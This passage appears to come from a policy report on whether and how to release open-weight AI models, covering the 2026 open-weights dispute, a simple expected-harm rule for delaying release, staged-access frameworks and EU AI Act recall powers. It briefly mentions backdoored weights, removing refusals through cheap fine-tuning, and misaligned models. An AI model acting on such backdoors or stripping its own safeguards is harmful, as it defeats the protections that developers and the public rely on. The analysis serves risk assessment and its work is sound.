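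The findings came too late to fix copies already downloaded, but they could still help hosts and improve OpenAI's next open-weight model. The promised tests could be the most useful part for everyone else, because a company could run them on its own fine-tuned model without waiting for OpenAI. Deployers of the larger gpt-oss would also have to run them, since a flaw in one size may not exist in the other, as with the two sizes of Llama 2.

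OpenAI could have held part of the contest earlier by offering the unreleased model through an API. Participants could then have found jailbreaks and tool misuse while there was still time to correct the weights. They could not have tested fine-tunes or quantized copies, because that requires the weights, and giving those to thousands of people would amount to a release. A developer could have a few auditors run those tests and open the rest to the public, leaving enough time after the contest to retrain the model and repeat the tests before release.

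## The 2026 dispute over open weights: how much permanence should count in a release decision

In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered taking action against such models, and technology companies began arguing publicly about open weights. Both sides accept that a developer cannot take back published weights, but they disagree about what a developer should have to show before publishing them.

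### The letter, Amodei's reply and Thinking Machines

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, technology companies urged US policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies had signed, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. The signatories include Google, Meta, Hugging Face, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and OpenAI signed later.

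The signatories concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams can find and repair vulnerabilities in an open model. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They support testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

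That last condition is hard to reconcile with permanence. If a developer waits for a demonstrated harm before adding protection, the weights that caused it will already be on other people's machines.

Anthropic did not sign and became the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, its chief executive, who wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

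Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he considers open weights irrelevant to that. His second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. He wrote that open weights may carry more of this risk because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

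On July 31 the American company Thinking Machines, which had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, set out a third position in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company calls safe open-weight models public goods but rejects releasing weights indiscriminately. It proposes to widen access in stages and to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. Under this proposal, the process may end without the weights being published.

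All three companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends. In these texts, none of the companies calls for a ban, and all support testing. They still disagree about whether testing should be compulsory and who bears the burden when its results are uncertain.

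### A rule for waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much its preservation is worth. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it after learning that it has little value as wilderness, but an owner who builds first cannot restore it. The chance to learn more therefore gives preservation extra value, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

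Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis credits the concept to Arrow and Fisher and to a 1974 paper by Henry. Delay has this value only if the outcome is also uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn something.

For a developer with a finished model, a simplified version of the argument is to wait if

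p × d × H > B.

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that more testing finds it. H is the harm avoided by finding the flaw before release instead of afterward, and B is the benefit lost by waiting. The left side is the harm the developer can expect to avoid through the extra testing.

In an invented example, p is 0.05, d is 0.6 and B is 1. If H is 100, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, which is more than B, so the developer should wait. If the developer offers the same model only through an API, it can correct the flaw soon after someone reports it, so finding the flaw earlier might avoid a harm of only 10. The left side is then 0.3, which is less than B, so the developer should go ahead.

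Permanence affects this calculation only through H. In the example it raises H by 90, which adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 90 = 2.7 to the expected benefit of waiting. This effect is large but limited. If the loss from delay exceeded 3, the developer should publish the weights at once, even though it could never take them back.

How much permanence should count also depends on the flaw. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden answers stays in the weights forever, but H is small because attackers can remove the refusals anyway. A memorized home address has a high H for the person who lives there, and d is also high because the developer can search its own training data for addresses. A delay of a few days is then easy to justify.

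Further testing also eventually stops being worth the delay, because each round that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely and the next round less valuable. The table continues the example with H at 100 and assumes that each round has a 60% chance of finding a flaw that earlier rounds missed.

| Round | Chance of a flaw before the round | Expected harm avoided by the round | Cost of waiting | Decision |
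|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0% | 3.0 | 1 | Wait and test |
| Second | 2.1% | 1.2 | 1 | Wait and test |
| Third | 0.8% | 0.5 | 1 | Publish |

A flaw exists in 5% of cases, and the first round misses it in 40% of those, or 2% of all cases. Another 95% of cases have no flaw, so the second value of p is 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.1%. The table's assumption is generous, because a developer who runs the same prompts again learns almost nothing, so each round needs a new method or new testers.

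The rule does not establish whether publication is safe, and this gap matters for backdoors. If a scanner has only a 10% chance of finding one and the other numbers are unchanged, the left side falls to 0.5, and waiting is not worthwhile because the developer would learn too little from this delay. The developer still has to compare the total expected harm, here 0.05 × 100 = 5, with the total benefit of publishing. If the harm is greater, the developer should keep the weights private until better tests exist.

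Nobody has measured p, d or H for a real release, and for the worst dangers H is little more than a guess. Someone who sets H at 20 gets 0.6 and publishes, while someone who sets it at 1,000 gets 30 and waits. The rule cannot settle their disagreement, but they can use it to see that they disagree about H. Thinking Machines acknowledges the same difficulty, leaving open what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and how uncertainty should affect the decision.

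### When similar models are already public

A developer can object that H is small if people can already download an equally dangerous model. This is the argument from marginal risk, and it has wide support. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies.

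Thinking Machines released Inkling largely on this ground. The company ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, could make an existing danger easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would have missed.

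The marginal-risk argument is sound for capabilities, because an attacker who already has an equally useful model gains little from a second one. It does not work for flaws specific to one set of weights. If a model contains a backdoor or has memorized someone's medical history, the existence of a similar model without those flaws does not protect the victims. A developer therefore still has to search its own weights for such flaws.

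The comparison also has to include time. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and have been for several years. If that lead holds, a developer that keeps a frontier model closed delays public access to its capabilities by roughly six months, because another company will then publish something similar. For this kind of danger, H covers only the harm of those six months. The delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair software or otherwise prepare.

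A harder problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer may publish a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over what is already public. If ten releases in a row each raise it by 5%, all ten pass. Together they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though nobody decided to accept an increase that large.

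Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release. Developers could do this by comparing a new model with the models that are public today and with those that were public on a fixed date, such as two years earlier. If the new model adds little risk compared with today's models but much more compared with the earlier ones, that would show that the risk is growing in increments.

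A single developer can do little about cumulative risk, because if the rest of the industry has already taken the first nine steps, refusing the tenth prevents only a small part of the harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) illustrates the industry's uneven caution. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which has open weights, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks reported in July 2025. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But the case shows why a limit on cumulative risk has to apply to many developers at once, as Amodei's mandatory tests would.

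### When more people look for flaws

The signatories of the July letter compare open weights with open-source software, whose developers found that transparency could be more secure than secrecy. There is good evidence that open weights help outsiders find flaws. Outsiders could measure how much of *Harry Potter* is in Llama because they had the weights, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner cannot work without them. Thinking Machines says researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open models directly.

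The second half of the comparison is weaker because discovering a vulnerability in a model does not fix the copies people already hold, and attackers can read the same published findings. The letter describes many teams discovering and remediating vulnerabilities, as if discovery led to fixes for models as it does for programs with regular updates.

When more people search for a flaw, someone is more likely to find it after release. Under the rule, this lowers H to the extent that deployers can then protect themselves. Deployers can test for and block a backdoor with a simple text trigger, so early discovery by outsiders could remove most of the harm. If the flaw is a memorized address, early discovery could increase the harm.

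The search is also uneven. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that it is hard to evaluate every model because there are so many, their designs differ and new ones keep appearing, and that it is especially hard when a test involves fine-tuning each one. Popular base models get most of the attention, and a company that runs an obscure merged model may be the only one that tests it.

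A developer can get much of the benefit of public scrutiny by giving outside auditors the weights before release, while it can still fix the problems they find. Public scrutiny is therefore a good reason to publish a model eventually, but it does little to justify skipping a few weeks of testing.

Amodei also disputes the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while organizing a defense would take years even in the best case. Thinking Machines considers the balance uncertain in cybersecurity as well. Defenders with a strong model can find and fix vulnerabilities first, but attackers can exploit the many systems that remain unpatched. The balance probably differs by field, so a developer cannot assume that an advantage for defenders in software also exists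 in biology.

### The safety costs of holding back

So far B has stood for ordinary benefits, such as cheaper products and new research. Restriction can also make people less safe, so B should include the harm that release would prevent.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who lose access to open models keep using AI through informal channels, foreign cloud companies or providers outside Western rules, where oversight is weaker. He also argues that countries without the hardware to train their own models become more dependent on those that have it. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools, and the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. This evidence is indirect because it concerns evasion of company rules and export controls, and neither case shows what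 people do when a developer postpones an open release.

Gomes also notes that attackers can remove safeguards from closed models whose developers allow fine-tuning. In an experiment he cites, ten harmful examples were enough to do this, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. But according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a provider can detect such an attack on a hosted model and revoke access, while nobody can do either once the weights are public.

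*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, models the argument mathematically. Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one another way. A state agency might steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years.

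From these times Commey derives how much an immediate release adds to each group's expected capability at a later date. If λ is the yearly rate at which a group finds substitutes, and a group that gets the model gains q, the release adds

q × e^(−λt)

after t years, because by then some of the group would have had a substitute anyway. After one year this gives 0.39q for the sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) and 0.50q for the defenders (λ = 0.70). On this measure, publication helps the defenders more.

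The third group, however, is opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but will not go to much trouble for it. They have almost no substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and a release adds nearly the full q. Whether publication makes people safer then depends on how many such attackers there are and how much harm they can do, compared with the good that the defenders do. Commey finds that each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to weights with minimal restrictions, is the best one under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumptions, so a developer can use the model to identify what it would need to find out, but not to decide what to do.

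Closed models also carry dangers. In a reply to a post by Amodei, the programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff are testing a new model, and considers open weights the mildest of the risks. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. The developer could not patch the stolen copies and would not have prepared anyone for that.

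These are good arguments against keeping all capable models closed permanently. They are weaker against a short delay, because the harm from withholding weights grows with time. A developer can reduce that harm further by offering the model through an API while the tests continue, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and by giving the weights early to defenders who need them. People who must run a model on their own machines, for privacy or because they lack a reliable connection, still have to wait.

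### Zones, evaluations and tiers

Several organizations have proposed procedures that a developer could follow without putting numbers into a formula.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a model's weights only if the model is in the green zone, which requires that the risk be acceptable even if others strip its safeguards or train it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release, for instance by offering an API or giving vetted researchers access while it evaluates full publication. A model in the red zone stays unpublished until a new evaluation.

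The developer chooses the zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds what society could withstand. Weights that are too dangerous this year can therefore become acceptable later if hospitals, software companies and others improve their defenses. Tse and colleagues also set the limit lower for open weights than for hosted models. Altered copies spread, so the developer has to plan for the most capable misuser even if most users have no special skill.

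The framework gives no numbers for combining the four considerations, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, also publishes open-weight models and would be judging its own products. Tse and colleagues call for third-party audits of models more capable than the best closed ones, and recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. Basing the measures on capability is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but a small, popular model can contain a backdoor or someone's phone number as easily as a large one.

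A sensible zone depends on good evidence, which most developers have not collected. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluations, largely designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to open ones. The paper proposes evaluation approaches for open weights and reviews 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family fulfilled approaches PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them. The signatories' confidence in public testing should be judged with this in mind, since outsiders began testing most of these models with little help from the developer.

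*Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows that a developer can do better. Before releasing this family of open models, the team tested both the versions it meant to publish and versions with the refusals removed. It also held long conversations in which a tester disguised bad intentions as harmless ones. Three outside evaluators (a security company and two Swiss government bodies) got early access to examine hacking ability, weapons risks and overall risk. The head of safety then advised on whether to release the model. The team wrote the report before release, so the report could have supported a decision not to publish.

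Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety, under standards that government AI safety institutes would help write. Most models could remain fully open. Credentialed researchers could download the weights of the most capable models under rules like those for medical databases such as the UK Biobank, while others could work with these models in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights inaccessible. Some future models might not be safe to open at any tier.

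Some of these options are easier to reverse than others. A developer can shut down a sandbox or cancel an API account, but it cannot delete a copy that a researcher has downloaded. One person can then share the file publicly, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models. A developer should therefore treat verified download as nearly as irreversible as publication, and test the model accordingly.

Offering a model through hosted fine-tuning is reversible, because customers train it on their own data but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than ordinary API access. The provider can still monitor what customers do and cut them off, so a company can adapt the model to its needs while the developer can still patch it.

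Early access helps defenders only if they have time to use it. In Commey's model, defenders get a head start if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate, a given defender has about a 14% chance of succeeding with two weeks of early access and a 74% chance with six months. Even with unlimited early access, the chance would be only 81%, because attackers would sometimes find a substitute first.

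| Proposal | What decides how open the model is | Choices short of publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones (Tse and colleagues) | Risk of the model and its modified versions, against society's defenses | API, vetted researchers, approved downloads | No numbers for drawing the lines |
| Staged path (Thinking Machines) | Evidence gathered at the previous stage | API, hosted fine-tuning, early access for defenders | No stated evidence for moving on |
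| Proportional evaluation (Paskov and colleagues) | Does not decide; improves the evidence | None of its own | Hardly any developer meets it |
| Tiers (Özcan and colleagues) | Demonstrated safety under a common standard | Verified download, sandbox | The common standard does not exist yet |

The proposals are fairly compatible, since a developer could use proportional evaluation to collect evidence, the zones to judge it, and stages or tiers to act on it. But the decision would still be voluntary, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it rests on each developer's own judgment. OpenAI published its worst-case test of gpt-oss, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting anything comparable.

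None of the proposals does much about derivatives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns that the gap between the model a developer evaluated and the models in use grows with each generation. A green rating is therefore reliable only for the modifications the developer tried.

### What a recall order under the EU AI Act could do

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

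For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as stopping further supply and a recall as a measure aimed at getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can do both in an afternoon. If the weights had been public for a year, a request to do either would have the same limit as a copyright order against Meta over a memorized book, because the developer could take down only its own copies. Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that this would achieve little.

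Other organizations could do some of the remaining work. The request goes to the provider, but hubs could choose to remove reposts. National authorities could act against risky products built on the model and sold in the EU, once they had identified them.

The Act also places few obligations on people who modify a model. As Gomes explains, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and the Commission's guidelines do not count minor adjustments. Removing a model's refusals is the change that matters most for safety, but it takes very little computing power, so a person who does it and uploads the result would probably not become a provider.

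A developer could also contest the order. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that EU law requires a regulator to calibrate its actions to their objectives. If a recall would leave most copies in use, the developer might argue that the measure is too burdensome for what it achieves. The Commission could more easily defend a narrower request, such as one for a prominent warning, a corrected version and an end to downloads of the old one.

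The prospect of a fine may still influence developers. A company that expects to pay for a flaw found after release has a reason to look for it beforehand, if it does enough business in Europe for the fine to matter. In effect, the law shifts some of H from the public to the developer. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, takes a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recognizes that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

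The Commission's power to restrict a model would be most effective between the model's announcement and the publication of its weights, such as the two-week gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If an evaluation then revealed a serious flaw, a request to withhold the weights would cover every copy, because the developer would still have them all.
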